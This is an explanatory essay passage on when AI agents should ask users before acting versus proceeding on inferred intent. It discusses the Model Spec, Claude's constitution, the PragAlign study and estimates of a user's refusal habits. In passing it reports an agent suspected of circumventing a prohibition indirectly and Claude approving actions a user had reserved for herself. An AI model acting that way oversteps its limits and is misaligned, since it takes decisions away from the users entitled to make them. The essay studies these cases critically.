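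In the boiler example, the user may dislike the email or may not want the landlord to hear from her at all. An agent that responded to her refusal by texting him would be guessing that she only disliked the email. Until she says more, it should treat the refusal as covering any contact with him.

Users should also be able to withdraw their consent. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw permission to read or delete the files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but reopened sessions kept it. Of the 21 permission systems they reviewed from research papers and open-source projects, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. People may agree more readily, and mean it more often, if they know they can change their minds.

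### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) told the assistant to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

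The new version of the Model Spec allows a model to infer what a user wants but limits what it can do with the inference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the user's. In the quoted passage's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. In the boiler example, then, an agent can't send the email just because it expects the user to agree tomorrow.

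According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the Spec also tells models to distinguish what a user has said from what the model has inferred, and not to treat a single request as a lasting preference. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a company's bank details have changed.

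That example is easy because almost anyone would want the agent to check. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. "Hmm, maybe, let me think about it" is a better test, because the agent could reasonably either ask about it or leave it alone.

Users can now override the Spec's rule about controlling side effects, but they have to do so explicitly, so a vague "go on" shouldn't be enough to release an agent from it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he notes that it may make little practical difference. He also reports a new instruction not to get round a prohibition by delegating the task or taking an indirect route. Salerno and colleagues' interviewee suspected his agent of doing this.

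Anthropic takes a similar position but relies more on judgment than on rules. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to pay attention to unstated standards, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time during a long task, they want Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making reversible choices. They consider stopping to confirm most worthwhile just before a destructive action. This matches the numerical example, where the same 52% chance that the user is unwilling favours asking about an email but going ahead with a reminder.

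Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires an assistant to get explicit consent for every step or to ask about every doubt. OpenAI's Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe intended behaviour, and KIberblick notes OpenAI's statement that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Michael and Roesner tested Claude several months after Anthropic published the constitution, and it still approved some actions that a user had asked to approve herself.

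### Asking only when the answer matters

Zhong and Hachisuka (2026), in *PragAlign*, built a system that helps users reply to other people's messages. One part reads the request and labels each relevant fact as observed, inferred or unknown. Another part decides whether to go ahead or ask the user a single question, which it can do only if the answer could change the reply. Suppose a professor has asked whether a report will be ready by Friday. If the user hasn't said how much is left to write, the system should ask, because the reply could be a promise or an apology depending on the answer. It has no reason to ask how long the user has known the professor if that wouldn't change the reply.

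Zhong and Hachisuka trained the system on pairs of situations that were identical except that one left out a decisive fact. This teaches it to ask when information is missing rather than when a topic sounds delicate. Examples in which it should go ahead also discourage it from asking every time.

The researchers tested the system in ten situations. They compared its replies with those the same language model gave without the system (the "direct" method) and those it gave with general instructions to consider relationship, channel and tone (the "rule" method). Native speakers ranked the three replies from 1 (best) to 3, without knowing which method had produced each one.

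| | Average rank, nine Chinese speakers | Average rank, three Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 1.97 |
| Rule | 2.08 | 2.17 |
| Direct | 2.31 | 1.87 |

The Chinese speakers clearly preferred PragAlign, which they ranked first in 51% of cases. The Japanese speakers showed no significant preference, but there were only three of them, so the test could have missed a large difference. When the Chinese speakers disliked a PragAlign reply, the reason was often that it was too long or too detailed.

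The comparison favours PragAlign because the language model received the answer whenever PragAlign asked a question, while the other two methods didn't get that information. Some of PragAlign's advantage may therefore come from having more information rather than from choosing the right moment to ask. The judges saw only the finished replies, so they couldn't assess whether the questions were worth the interruption.

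An assistant should at least check that an answer could change its reply before it asks a question, but that isn't always enough. In the boiler example, a truthful answer would still matter at 72%, because a yes would lead the agent to send an email it would otherwise drop. But the expected benefit of asking is only 0.28, slightly less than the penalty for asking. PragAlign helps users write to other people, so its results don't show whether it can tell when its own user is reluctant.

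### One person's habits

Zhong and Hachisuka decline to infer the right reply from a cultural label. In the example, an agent that used the 50% and 20% figures would ask the user about her email, while one that assumed the 60% and 10% figures because of her name would silently drop it. National labels are a poor guide to how one person refuses, so that assumption might lose her an email she wanted.

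The language she is writing in is a better starting point, but her past behaviour can soon outweigh it. Wu and colleagues' system predicted 66.9% of decisions correctly without data on the person's earlier choices. Adding their choices from one to four earlier requests improved its accuracy by 10.8%. People's preferences also stayed fairly consistent within one type of situation, such as health or finance, and often resembled those of other participants.

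An agent could combine the two kinds of evidence by treating the general estimate as if it were a few earlier observations of the user. Suppose it gives the 52% figure the weight of four observations. The user has then said "I'll think about it" ten times, and nine of those turned out to be refusals. The new estimate is:

(0.52 × 4 + 9) / (4 + 10) ≈ 0.79

The agent should now drop the matter when she says it. If only two of the ten had been refusals, the estimate would be about 0.29 and the agent should ask instead.

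In practice, the agent may not know which of the ten were refusals. If she never returned to a proposal, she may have been declining it or may have forgotten it. The agent can also misread her approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that people who repeatedly click "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, so an agent shouldn't conclude that they want it to make the same decision for them in future. Michael and Roesner criticise two systems that change their rules after each choice a user makes and give her no way to prevent or reverse the change.

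An assistant needs much less evidence of a user's habits to justify dropping a subject sooner than to justify acting without a yes. On the same assumptions, the user would have to follow "I'll think about it" with a genuine yes about 65 times in a row before the assistant's best choice was to send the email without asking.
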